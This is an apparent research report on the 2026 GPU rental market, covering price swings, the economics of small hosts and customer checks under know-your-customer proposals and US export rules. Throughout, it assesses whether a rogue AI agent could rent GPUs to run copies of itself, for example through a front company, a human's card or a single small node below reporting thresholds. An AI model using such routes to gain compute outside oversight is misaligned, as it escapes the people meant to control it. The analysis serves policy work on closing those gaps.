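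The more serious credit squeeze came too late to explain the March shortage or the rise in rents. Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened* reports that Arkady Volozh, chief executive of the neocloud Nebius, acknowledged in October 2026 that some debt markets had temporarily dried up. By then H100 rents had been climbing for a year. The squeeze might still reduce the supply of GPUs in 2027.

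### The fall in May and June

Rents rose unevenly through 2026. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in one month. Ornn's price rose only 35% over the whole period from January to late October, so H100 rents must have fallen substantially before or after that month.

Rental prices for newer chips fell. An analyst quoted in BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* said the H200 had gone from $7 to $4 in three weeks. Ornn's B200 price then fell 31%, from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, according to finanzen.ch's *Schrillen die Alarmglocken bei der NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026).

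In April, SemiAnalysis argued that rents could go much higher before customers cut back, because AI tools returned five to ten times what they cost. But finanzen.ch attributes the June fall to customers cutting back. Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by April, as about 5,000 engineers used Claude Code at $500 to $2,000 each per month, and it then capped spending at $1,500 per employee. Anthropic also began charging subscribers full rates for some agent use on 15 June. It had announced this change in May, but the change can explain only part of the fall, which began two weeks before it took effect.

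Whatever caused the fall, it did not last. By early August, Silicon Data put the B200's rental price at $5.50 to $5.80, above its level at the start of the year. A claim in June that the shortage was over would have been wrong within two months, which is a good reason for caution about reading November's decline that way.

### The November price cuts

In October Musk said that SpaceX had looked for GPUs to rent, including old H100s, and found none. He added that SpaceX could rent out its own computing capacity "several times over", but within about five weeks the company was cutting prices.

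SemiAnalysis reported SpaceX's price cuts in a note to institutional clients on 24 November, so the public knows of them mainly through news reports. According to *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, SpaceX cut its asking price for short-term rental of small Blackwell clusters by roughly 20 to 35%, from $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour down to $10 to $12.

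SpaceX was also looking for new tenants for about 50,000 H200s that it rents to Anthropic, offering them from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. Parekh's newsletter *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) compares this with a market rate of $6.53 and treats Anthropic's departure as settled. Other accounts of the note are less certain. CafeF's Vietnamese report *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) says only that Anthropic may not renew, and adds that neither company has confirmed it. Musk claims that Anthropic wants to rent much more.

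The $5 offer is weaker evidence of a falling market than it looks. It is for delivery months later, when many more chips should be available, and a customer renting thousands of GPUs would expect a discount anyway. If fully rented at $5, the 50,000 chips would earn SpaceX about $180 million a month, or 6% of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay from December. But 50,000 GPUs is a very large number for smaller hosts, nearly a hundred times the size of the largest underused clusters that Cheah described in 2024.

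SpaceX had particular reasons to cut prices early. Parekh cites SemiAnalysis's explanation that SpaceX wants to find tenants quickly because most of its leases are short and many new chips arrive in 2027. SpaceX also plans to expand its capacity from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 13 a year later, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reports that Musk had already been pressing employees to earn more from each GPU.

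But the cooling went beyond SpaceX. Parekh cites Ornn's figures for how far rental prices for several chips fell from their recent peaks. These can be compared with the rise that Andreessen Horowitz reported, also from Ornn's data.

| Chip | Rise, January to late October 2026 | Fall from recent peak to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35% | no figure |
| H200 | 160% | 16% |
| B200 | 120% | 9% |
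| B300 | no figure | 24% |

Even after these falls, an H200 or B200 cost about twice as much to rent as in January. The B200's price had also fallen far less than it did in June. The B300's price, though, had been falling since mid-October, about when Musk was complaining that he could find no GPUs.

The most worrying news for hosts came from a report in The Information, dated 30 November by Head Topics' *NVIDIA製AI半導体の売れ残り発生、レンタル価格30-40%下落で市場変化*. According to NOWnews, an executive at an inference provider told The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% in a few weeks. Cheah had just agreed leases of three to five years on two kinds of Blackwell chip, at up to 20% below the October average. Both men are buyers, and the executive is anonymous, so 20% is the safer figure. Either drop would be unusually large, because long-contract prices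 normally change less than short-term ones, and short-term B200 rents had fallen only 9%.

Sellers also outnumbered buyers at a GPU contract trading event run by a company called Haight Street Compute, where 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Such an event probably attracts people who need to get rid of capacity, and the percentages don't show how many GPUs each attendee had. A comparison with a similar event in March would be more informative. Server suppliers were meanwhile offering discounts and faster delivery to clear unsold stock, whereas in January they had been raising prices.

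JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American limits on Chinese firms' use of data centres in Southeast Asia could also free up chips there. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, maintained that the world had still built far too little computing capacity, and NOWnews noted that prices had recovered slightly in the last days before its report.

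### Two readings of the cuts

CafeF reports that New Street Research, a market analysis firm, thinks SpaceX simply cut its price for small customers to near what Anthropic and Google already paid under their own contracts, and does not see a collapse. IT之家 likewise puts the new small-cluster price level with the price for large customers. Small renters had been paying perhaps a third more because they had no alternative.

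New Street's reading explains SpaceX's price list well, but the extra charge came from the shortage, and SpaceX could have kept it if small customers still had no alternative. The reading also leaves out the fall in Ornn's prices, which come from deals across the market.

Musk's explanation covers more of the evidence. He said rents were rising, sometimes considerably, for large unified clusters suited to training, and falling for anything below about 5,000 GPUs. He claimed that the average rent SpaceX received was still going up. If he is right, Cheah could get a cheaper lease in the same month that a large laboratory paid more. Nebius had also reported rising prices per megawatt at an auction in October. But Musk has a strong interest in giving this explanation, because Anthropic supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. No public index separates large clusters from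 small ones in a way that would test his claim.

The disagreement matters mostly to investors. All sides accept that small, short rentals became cheaper, and those are what a rogue agent would be looking for. Five thousand GPUs is 625 full nodes, so a renter who wanted one node, or even a hundred, would benefit from falling prices as much in Musk's account as in SemiAnalysis's.

It is not clear whether H100 rents also fell. The latest reading, $2.74 an hour on 16 October, was 1.8% lower than a week earlier but 4.6% higher than a month earlier, and none of the November reports includes an H100 price. Some decline is likely, since customers who can get a cheaper H200 have less reason to pay a high price for an H100. But the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for an H200 was still over 80% more than an H100 cost in October, so the H200's price would have had to fall much further to compete.

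## Why a small host with idle GPUs sells at almost any price

The full cost of a GPU is everything the host pays to own and run it, including the purchase, the interest on any loan and the data-centre space. Renting it out for one more hour adds only the running cost, which is mostly electricity. A business that expects to earn less than the full cost should not buy the GPU. But once it has bought one, it can't recover the purchase money by leaving the chip idle, so it is better off accepting any rent above the running cost.

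### The two costs of an H100

A GPU server costs little to run. Suppose an eight-GPU server draws 10.2 kilowatts, cooling and other overhead add 30%, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The server then uses about 13.3 kilowatts and costs $1.06 an hour to run, or $0.13 per GPU. With electricity at $0.20, that rises to $0.33 per GPU. A reader who commented on Cheah's article assumed a little under 1 kilowatt per H100, which would lower both figures. An idle server also uses some power unless the host switches it off, so renting it out probably adds less to the host's costs than these figures suggest.

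The full cost is far higher. Cheah calculated in 2024 what a host would need to charge for a new H100 that cost $50,000 to buy and install. He assumed that the chip would last five years and be rented the whole time, and that the rent would gradually fall by half. On those assumptions, a host that started at less than $1.65 an hour would lose money, and one that started below $2.85 would have earned more in the stock market.

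The $1.65 break-even price is slightly too low. A rent that starts there and falls steadily to half that level over five years averages about $1.24 an hour. Over those 43,800 hours, the host would collect $54,200, which pays back the $50,000 and leaves $4,200 for electricity. At $0.13 an hour, electricity would cost about $5,700, so the break-even price is closer to $1.70.

The $2.85 figure looks too high. A host starting at that price would collect $93,600, which Cheah describes as a return of barely more than 10% a year. That would be roughly right if all the money arrived at the end of the fifth year, but customers pay as they go, and they pay most in the early years. The standard calculation, which accounts for this timing, gives about 26% a year after electricity. A host that wanted 10% could start at about $2.11.

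Both calculations leave out some costs. Data-centre space cost $140 to $155 per kilowatt in early 2026, according to ServerNews. If that is a monthly rate, as is usual, space adds about $0.26 per GPU-hour and raises the break-even price from $1.70 to about $2.04, before staff costs. Cheah also warned in the same article that a new cluster might be unprofitable below $2.25, depending on its operating costs. For a host that rents its space, $2.25 is probably a better guide than $1.65.

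Cheah also called full utilisation an unreasonable assumption. If customers rent the GPU only 60% of the time, the host has to recover nearly the same costs from far fewer hours.

| Starting rent needed per GPU-hour | 100% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| To break even (Cheah) | $1.65 | $2.75 |
| To match the stock market (Cheah) | $2.85 | $4.75 |
| To break even, with electricity at $0.13 | $1.70 | $2.71 |
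| To earn 10% a year, standard calculation | $2.11 | $3.41 |

At 60% utilisation, the usual on-demand price of about $3 in late 2024 brought in less per GPU than a one-year contract at $2. This is why a host may give a large discount to a customer who guarantees to keep its GPUs busy.

Debt raises the full cost further. A host that borrowed the whole $50,000 for five years at an illustrative 12% would owe about $1,110 a month, or $1.52 for every hour, whether or not the GPU is rented. Patel and Nishball write that hyperscalers have the lowest cost of capital and new neoclouds usually the highest. Two hosts with identical H100s can therefore have very different full costs, although their running costs are nearly the same.

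Rents did not fall as steadily as Cheah assumed. A host that installed an H100 in October 2024 and rented it out on successive one-year contracts could have charged about $2.00 an hour, then $1.70, then perhaps $2.65. Over three years it would have earned about $52,000 after electricity, enough to recover the purchase price with two years of the chip's life left. Cheah's advice not to buy H100s was too pessimistic for hosts that could get such contracts, though many small hosts could not.

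### Why a host accepts $1.50

Suppose a host has already paid $50,000 for each of its H100s and can only find customers at a rent that starts at $1.50 an hour and halves over five years. It will collect about $49,300 per GPU and spend $5,700 on electricity, losing $6,400. If it refuses those customers and nobody else comes, it loses the full $50,000.

The same is true of a single month. The host with the 12% loan earns about $1,000 after electricity from a GPU rented out around the clock at $1.50 an hour. That leaves it about $115 short of its loan payment, a gap it can perhaps cover from savings. If the GPU sits idle, the host is short the whole $1,110.

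By this logic a host should accept anything above $0.13, but in practice one reason to hold out for more is that existing customers would also get the lower price. A host with 60 of its 100 GPUs rented at $2.50 earns $150 an hour. If it cuts the price to $1.50 for everyone and fills the other 40, it still earns $150 but has a higher electricity bill. A host with 20 of its 100 GPUs rented would triple its income with the same cut, from $50 to $150. The emptiest hosts therefore have the most reason to cut their prices openly.

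A host with more customers can offer discounts privately. Cheah notes that most providers showed their full prices only after a customer logged in or asked for a quote. Auctions and resale sites also let a host sell idle GPUs cheaply without changing the price on its own website.

Support costs money too. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) assume that an engineer costs $200,000 a year, or around $100 per working hour. An eight-GPU server rented for a day at $1.50 per GPU-hour brings in $288 and uses about $25 of electricity. If the customer needs three hours of an engineer's help, the host spends about $300 on support and loses money on the rental. Very low prices therefore make more sense for customers who can manage without help.

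A host gives up almost nothing by renting out an idle GPU for one night at $1.50, but one that agreed to $1.50 for a whole year in October 2025 would have missed most of the 2026 rise in prices.

Finally, another customer may want the GPU. In March 2026, when a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour, a host that accepted $1.50 would have given up another $0.85 an hour that the next customer would have paid. During a shortage, a host will accept no less than the next customer would pay, so its running cost hardly matters.

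### The scramble for customers

SF Compute began as a two-person startup making audio models and became a marketplace for GPU time because it had rented too many GPUs. The founders signed a one-year lease on a GPU cluster, used it for 30 days and sublet it for the other eleven months to pay the bill, according to Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble*. Latent Space's *SF Compute* (2025), an interview with Conrad, describes the company as an AI lab that avoided bankruptcy by selling GPU clusters. A near-bankruptcy is a good founding story for a company that now sells GPU time, but it is also what one would expect when a small startup leases a cluster for a year and needs it for a month.

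A leaseholder like this can accept even less than a GPU's owner. If its lease already includes electricity, an extra hour costs it nothing. A startup paying $3 an hour on a one-year lease would still owe about $24,000 per GPU after the first month. It could recover half of that by subletting at $1.50 an hour, or about $4,000 at $0.50.

Companies that had reserved H100s for several years were in a similar position. Cheah suggests that many had paid in advance and then switched to fine-tuning before their late H100s arrived, which made some of the hardware "obsolete on arrival". He thought some of these buyers had still not lost out, because they had already trained the model they needed to raise money from investors. Whatever they got for reselling the remaining time was a bonus, so they had little reason to hold out for a good price.

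Owners of underused clusters, typically with 8 to 64 servers, also rented them out cheaply. Cheah explains that they would rather undercut the market and be sure of a customer than compete with the main providers and perhaps get none. Some set a fixed price, while others listed their GPUs on an open marketplace or auctioned them. Cheah thought the marketplaces and the auctions, where H100s went for $1 to $2 an hour in August 2024, pushed prices down the most.

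Larger hosts competed on price too. According to SemiAnalysis, hosts prioritised utilisation before late 2025, partly to earn what they could before the next generation of GPUs reduced the rent on the old one. Some hosts also advertised aggressively. Patel and colleagues observed in March 2025 that the GPU clouds they rated lowest often sent AI-generated advertising spam.

Some of these discounts reflected poor quality, and Nanos, Shan and Cheang warn buyers that an aggressive discount is a sign of it. They estimate that for a company training a large model on thousands of GPUs, breakdowns and delays add about 6% to the cost of a good neocloud and about 21% to that of a mediocre one. For a company that runs models on single servers, the difference is only about 0.5%, because other servers can take over when one fails. These figures are calculated from assumed failure rates, which draw on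 tests and customer interviews.

A mediocre host has to offer big discounts to attract large training jobs. But customers who run models on single servers lose little by choosing such a host, so its idle servers are a bargain for them. Nanos and colleagues report that inference providers find and successfully use idle capacity at lower-tier hosts around the world.

Prices never fell to the running cost, however. Even at $1 an hour, an H100 earned its owner more than seven times what its electricity cost. One reason is that low prices attract customers. At $0.50 an hour, many people would presumably have run experiments that they would not have run at $2 an hour, and they would have bid against each other for the available GPUs. Because of this demand, hosts did not all have to accept the lowest price at which renting out a GPU was still worthwhile.

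### Who the small hosts are

The small host under the most pressure is probably a new neocloud with debt. Patel and Nishball found in 2024 that most new neoclouds had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not installed any yet, and that the usual cluster had between 256 and 2,048 GPUs. According to Contrary Research, many customers will not sign a binding contract with a neocloud until they have seen the chips installed, while lenders will not lend money for the chips until a customer has signed. A neocloud that manages to borrow to buy GPUs before signing a customer has loan payments to make from the start and possibly no customers.

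A small host also depends on its suppliers when something breaks. The owner of one small host, who writes on Hacker News as latchkey, complained that a server had been down for over a month because its manufacturer had not repaired it. He called it a "$250k+ 350lbs paperweight". If a host has ten servers and one is down for a month, it loses a tenth of its possible income for that month while its loan payments stay the same.

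The largest neoclouds have debt too, and CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN all had net losses in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. But they are much better protected against idle GPUs. CoreWeave had $133 billion in future orders and expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Nvidia can also buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity under a $6.3 billion agreement, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. A neocloud with 500 GPUs has no such buyer for its unsold capacity.

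Former cryptocurrency miners are another kind of host. Network World's *Neoclouds gain momentum in a supply-constrained world* (2026) divides neoclouds into startups and converted miners, and gives TeraWulf and IREN as examples of converted miners. But Measured AI classes both companies as landlords, which own land and grid connections and lease powered buildings to neoclouds. IREN does rent out GPUs, but its $9.7 billion GPU contract with Microsoft means it is not a small host. A miner that only leases out its building has no idle GPUs to sell, so fewer former miners would take part in a price war than their number in the AI business suggests. A miner that does own GPUs may have cheap electricity, and therefore a running cost even lower than $0.13.

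Other hosts are companies with a spare cluster, including AI startups and the venture capital firms that bought GPUs for them. Renting out GPUs is not their main business, so a low price does not threaten their survival, and they may be happy to recover part of the cost. They can also join a marketplace quickly. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Zhang of the marketplace Hyperbolic said that a cluster could join its network within five minutes of the owner installing the software. Zhang was promoting Hyperbolic, and a cluster with unusual networking would presumably take longer.

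The smallest hosts are individuals who list a machine or two on a marketplace. Few of them are likely to own H100s, because according to Patel and Nishball, one eight-GPU server cost about $256,000 to $270,000 in 2024. They are more likely to own GPUs once used to mine cryptocurrency. According to Cheah, most of these were useless for training but could run models with fewer than 10 billion weights reasonably well. A host who has already recouped the price of a graphics card has almost no costs except electricity. But *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that users compared renting single machines on some marketplaces to Russian roulette, because so many things could be wrong with the machines.

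The same guide gives the best available count of hosts. SemiAnalysis was tracking 124 providers in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. The count rose by more than two-thirds in 13 months while H100 rents were falling, although some of the added hosts may have existed before SemiAnalysis found them. The shortage may have attracted more hosts since November 2025, and SemiAnalysis has published a third edition of its ratings, which CoreWeave announced in September 2026.

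The 209 providers include hyperscalers, marketplaces and government-backed projects as well as small hosts, and Patel and colleagues noted in March 2025 that many neoclouds on their list were not yet ready for customers. Nanos, Nishball and Shen rated 84 of the 209 and estimated that their guide covered 95% of the market by volume, which would leave about 5% for the other 125. They recommended only 37 of the 84. The rest had problems such as outdated GPUs or no basic security audit, or SemiAnalysis could not test them, sometimes because they had sold out.

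There are probably more than a hundred small GPU rental companies, but together they have only a small share of the world's rentable GPUs. The number of individual owners must be higher, because SemiAnalysis counts a marketplace such as Vast.ai as one provider, no matter how many people list their machines there.

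## What GPU hosts check before they rent

Every GPU host has to learn enough about its customers to get paid. How much more it learns depends mostly on how the customer rents. Someone who wants one GPU right away fills in a web form. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team. For an order that large, the host may already do something like a know-your-customer check to make sure it gets paid.

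The table sets out what a host would normally learn from four ways of renting. Individual hosts may ask for more or less.

| How the customer rents | Identity | Payment | Use | After sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contract | The company, its signatories and often its finances | Bank transfer, often with a deposit | Number of GPUs, networking and usually a stated purpose | GPU-hours, late payments, support requests |
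| Self-service account with a card | Name, email and billing address | A card that the issuing bank accepts | Type and number of GPUs | GPU-hours, failed payments, complaints |
| Marketplace | The marketplace holds the account | The marketplace collects the money | The owner sees a job on the machine | The owner sees how busy the machine is, and the marketplace sees the account |
| Service that takes cryptocurrency | Whatever the sign-up form asks for | A transfer from a wallet | Type and number of GPUs | GPU-hours, remaining balance, complaints |

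A host learns the most about who a customer is when they negotiate a contract, but it may still not know what the GPUs are being used for. According to SemiAnalysis, the big AI laboratories very often rent bare metal, running their own software directly on the servers. The host knows how many GPUs a laboratory has and how they are networked, because the laboratory ordered that setup, but it would not normally see which model is running.

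With a self-service account, the host relies heavily on the bank that issued the card. The bank has identified the cardholder but shares little of what it knows, so the host mainly learns that the card works and the billing details match. Some hosts also limit how many GPUs a new account can rent, since a customer may run up a bill before paying.

On a marketplace, the owner of the machine is best placed to notice a strange job but may not know who is running it.

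A cryptocurrency payment comes from a wallet identified by a string of characters rather than a name, and no bank has checked the owner's identity for the host. The host can still ask for identity documents. Most cryptocurrencies also record every payment publicly, so investigators can sometimes trace the money to an exchange that has its customers' identities on file, though this helps more after an incident than at sign-up.

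Nobody seems to have published a systematic survey or test of GPU hosts' customer checks. SemiAnalysis has rated 84 hosts, but its guide is for buyers, who mainly care whether the GPUs work. We can therefore say what each kind of rental tends to reveal about the customer, but not what share of hosts ask for an identity document or how often they turn someone away.

### What the existing checks are for

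Most of these checks protect the host from losing money or breaking the law. Hosts use credit checks to judge whether a customer will keep paying for the length of a contract. A company set up to act for a rogue agent would probably have no accounts or trading history. The host might ask questions about this, but it might equally ask for a larger deposit, and if the customer pays in advance, the host has little credit risk to investigate.

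Hosts check cards because they lose the rent if the real cardholder later disputes the charge. These checks could well stop an agent that paid with stolen card details, which is a realistic case because an agent with no lawful income has to get money another way. They would reveal much less about a person who used their own card to rent GPUs for the agent.

Sanctions screening compares the customer's name with government lists, such as the US list of specially designated nationals. AI agents are not on these lists, so screening would flag an agent's rental only if the person or company acting for it was already under sanctions for another reason.

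Export controls make hosts question customers more closely, because they have to find out who owns a customer and where the owner is based. A front company would have to name an owner. But the host is trying to learn, for example, whether the customer is Chinese, and may stop asking once it is satisfied that the customer isn't.

Hosts also act on complaints, for instance when a rented machine is attacking other computers. This check depends more on what the customer does than the other usual checks do. An agent that used its GPUs to break into other systems might lose them after a complaint, but one that only ran a copy of itself would look much like the many companies that rent GPUs to run open-weight models.

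### Know-your-customer checks for computing

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make computing providers check their customers roughly as banks do. They suggested requiring this above a threshold of about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. A host can measure this without looking at the customer's data, because it already counts GPU-hours for billing and can convert them into a total number of calculations. Warnings would go off at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

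The host would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, and a list of directors. For key staff and owners, it would record full name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number, and it would check what it could against official registries. The customer would also outline what the computing was for and give details of any subtenants. Afterwards the host would watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training when the customer had said it would run a model.

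Under Egan and Heim's proposal, hosts would report to the government any customer who matched a high-risk profile. Most of the warning signs Egan and Heim list concern links to particular countries, but one is an unclear source of money. That sign seems the most likely to expose a company acting for a rogue agent.

Egan and Heim consider rogue agents in a footnote. They describe an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing, perhaps to copy itself, and they say that hosts should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But their threshold would almost never catch a rogue agent. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, a node of eight H100s costs about $190,000 a year, so an agent renting one would take about 260 years to spend $50 million. Egan and Heim also say that their paper covers the development of AI models and leaves the computing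 used to run them for later work.

Lowering the threshold enough to include an agent on a single node would also include most small customers. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use far less than the threshold, a few to use far more, and hardly any to fall in between. That would let a host find the developers of the most advanced models by checking only a handful of customers, but the agent would be among the many small ones.

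A 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to make American hosts verify and record the identity of anyone opening an account, to combat cyberattacks. Egan and Heim briefly suggested combining this requirement with their own scheme, so that all accounts would get light checks and those above a compute threshold would get full ones. The light checks matter far more for rogue agents than the full ones do.

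Even the full checks would identify a person, who may not be making the decisions. Egan and Heim follow a US Treasury rule in defining a beneficial owner as an individual who substantially controls a company or owns at least 25% of it. An AI agent directing a company would control it in practice but would not be an individual, so the form would show the human owner. That would give investigators somebody to question, but it would not tell the host that it was renting to an AI agent.

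*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper Heim co-wrote on hosts as regulatory intermediaries, distinguishes identity verification, workload classification (working out what kind of job is running) and compute accounting (adding up how much computing a customer has used). If an agent rented one node, compute accounting would show a small, ordinary total, and workload classification would show, at best, that the customer was running a model. The host would have to rely almost entirely on identity verification.

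Workloads are hard to classify. Egan and Heim suggest looking at GPU-hours, the type of cluster and how its GPUs are networked, which the host knows from the order. They don't want hosts to inspect code or data, because customers expect privacy. Some hosts sell confidential computing, which is designed so that even the host cannot read what is on the machine.

Customers may also split their work among several hosts to stay below a threshold. Bank customers did this when American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Congress eventually made it a crime. Hosts could detect some of it by comparing records, although competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim are fairly hopeful that hosts could share such information, since US authorities have said that companies can share information about cybersecurity threats without raising competition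 concerns. However, an agent that needs only one node would not have to split its work.

The history of banking also suggests that hosts might ignore the rules. American banks largely failed to file the required reports from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in filings. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be easier to run because it would affect only a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. That makes sense for training runs on the scale of GPT-4, but it would not hold for light checks on every account at more than 200 hosts, many of them small companies with no compliance staff.

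### What the law requires

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that American cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. American hosts do have to obey sanctions law, and since 19 November 2026 many hosts abroad have also had to look into who owns their customers. That requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre abroad that later starts providing such access also needs a licence, and one that already did so has until 17 February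 2027 to get one, according to *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

The licence requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 nodes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch figure of 750. Renting that many at the October price would cost about $1.5 million a month.

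A small host with 512 H100s could rent them all to a single Chinese company without reaching the threshold, unless its data centre was linked to others. But a rental below the threshold can still be unlawful. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) points out that the rule separately prohibits supplying chips "for" a company from one of these countries, for example if that company is their exclusive or primary user. That may rule out renting whole servers to such a company.

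The rule also makes it risky for suppliers not to ask how a foreign data centre screens its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves the matter, the law presumes that it knew about the prohibited use. Suppliers also have to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A host that wants more Nvidia chips therefore has a commercial reason to know its customers. The pressure is presumably weaker on a small host that already has all the GPUs it needs.

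Two law firms describe the rule's scope more broadly than the Bureau does. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats a customer as restricted if it is located in one of the listed countries, or is owned or controlled by someone there. The Bureau's text covers only customers that are headquartered in those countries or whose ultimate parent is. The difference may come from the duty to investigate customers, which does extend to direct and indirect ownership. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations for which chip shipments now need a licence. The Bureau's summary names only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, possibly because the Emirates come under an older requirement that the rule restores.

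The rule applies only to exporting chips, re-exporting them, or transferring them within a foreign country, despite the phrase "data centers, wherever located." A host whose GPUs have never left the United States probably has no new duty under it.

The Bureau's rule may not be legally secure either. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing ones were insufficient. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January. The Bureau then issued its rule under existing law, so a host that lost customers might have grounds to challenge it.

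The rule's main limitation against rogue agents is that an agent acting through a company with no connection to the listed countries would be outside the licence requirement, however many GPUs it rented. The rule might still help indirectly if hosts that have to set up ownership checks for large customers decide to use them for all customers.

### When the customer has customers of its own

All these checks cover only the business that signs up. When a renter sublets part of its cluster, as SemiAnalysis heard was happening in early 2026, the owner still has the same customer and receives the same payments. The subtenant's use may also be hard to notice. If a company rents 64 nodes and sublets one, the owner sees 64 busy nodes, as it would if the company were using them all itself.

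A renter that sublets its GPUs becomes a host, often without meaning to, and has to decide whom to accept and what to ask them. A startup trying to recover part of its rent for a few months is unlikely to have a compliance department and may not have thought about export controls.

According to SemiAnalysis, a neocloud can borrow on very good terms when a hyperscaler rents its GPUs and resells them to an AI laboratory, because the hyperscaler has an excellent credit rating. A careful credit check can therefore assess a company that never runs anything on the GPUs.

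The November rule also covers indirect access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that this includes renting to an unrestricted company that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or merely provides it with models. Existing contracts may not require customers to disclose their own customers, so hosts may have to rewrite them to get this information. Disclosure clauses could also help a host learn about other subtenants, including any acting for a rogue agent, but the host would still depend mostly on what its customer chose to report.

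Egan and Heim partly anticipated the problem. They asked for details of subtenants and also suggested that the government might search the dark web, where people trade anonymously, for hidden resale of large amounts of computing. Such searches would be more likely to find a cluster than a single subtenant on one node.

### Chinese companies that rented what they could not buy

The clearest case of restricted customers renting GPUs comes from Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced chips as the United States tightened controls on selling them to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in these countries rented computing to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips.

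These hosts do not seem to have been deceived. An American rule of October 2023 had banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it left unclear whether renting counted. The Bureau's advice suggested that it didn't. Chinese customers were also important to the region's data centres. In November 2026, The Business Times reported, some of the centres were looking for American clients to replace them. So the hosts knew, at least in general, where their customers came from, and had some reason to think they could serve them.

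GPU hosts did have one warning, in guidance that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau said that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Hosts and their suppliers should therefore have asked what a model was for, but the guidance did not ban Chinese customers.

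The Bureau now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. If the Bureau is right, many hosts broke the law even though they knew who their customers were.

A case in which a customer hid its identity would be better evidence about rogue agents. The Vanguard USA, again relaying TechCrunch, mentions Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government has reportedly wanted to put on a trade blacklist. That is an unproven suspicion about a buyer of chips, and does not establish who rented GPUs from whom or what any host knew. The Southeast Asian rentals are much better documented, but they mostly show that hosts will accept a known customer when the business is profitable and the law is unclear, which leaves open whether the same hosts would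 have recognised a customer posing as someone else.

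## Whether oversupply weakens customer checks

Oversupply is said to weaken customer checks because a host that turns away an unknown renter loses the whole rent if the GPU would otherwise sit idle, but almost nothing if other customers are waiting.

### The host's choice

Suppose a host can either rent out a GPU for an hour to someone it has not checked, or refuse and hope that a checked customer comes along. It earns more by accepting the unchecked renter if

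*p*(1 − *d*) − *c* − *L* > *u*(*p* − *c* − *v*)

Here *p* is the price, *d* is the share of the payment that the host expects to lose to stolen cards and unpaid bills, and *c* is the running cost. *L* is the expected penalty, which is the chance that the rental gets the host into trouble multiplied by the cost of that trouble. On the right-hand side, *u* is the chance of filling the hour with a checked customer, and *v* is the cost of checking that customer. All amounts are per GPU-hour.

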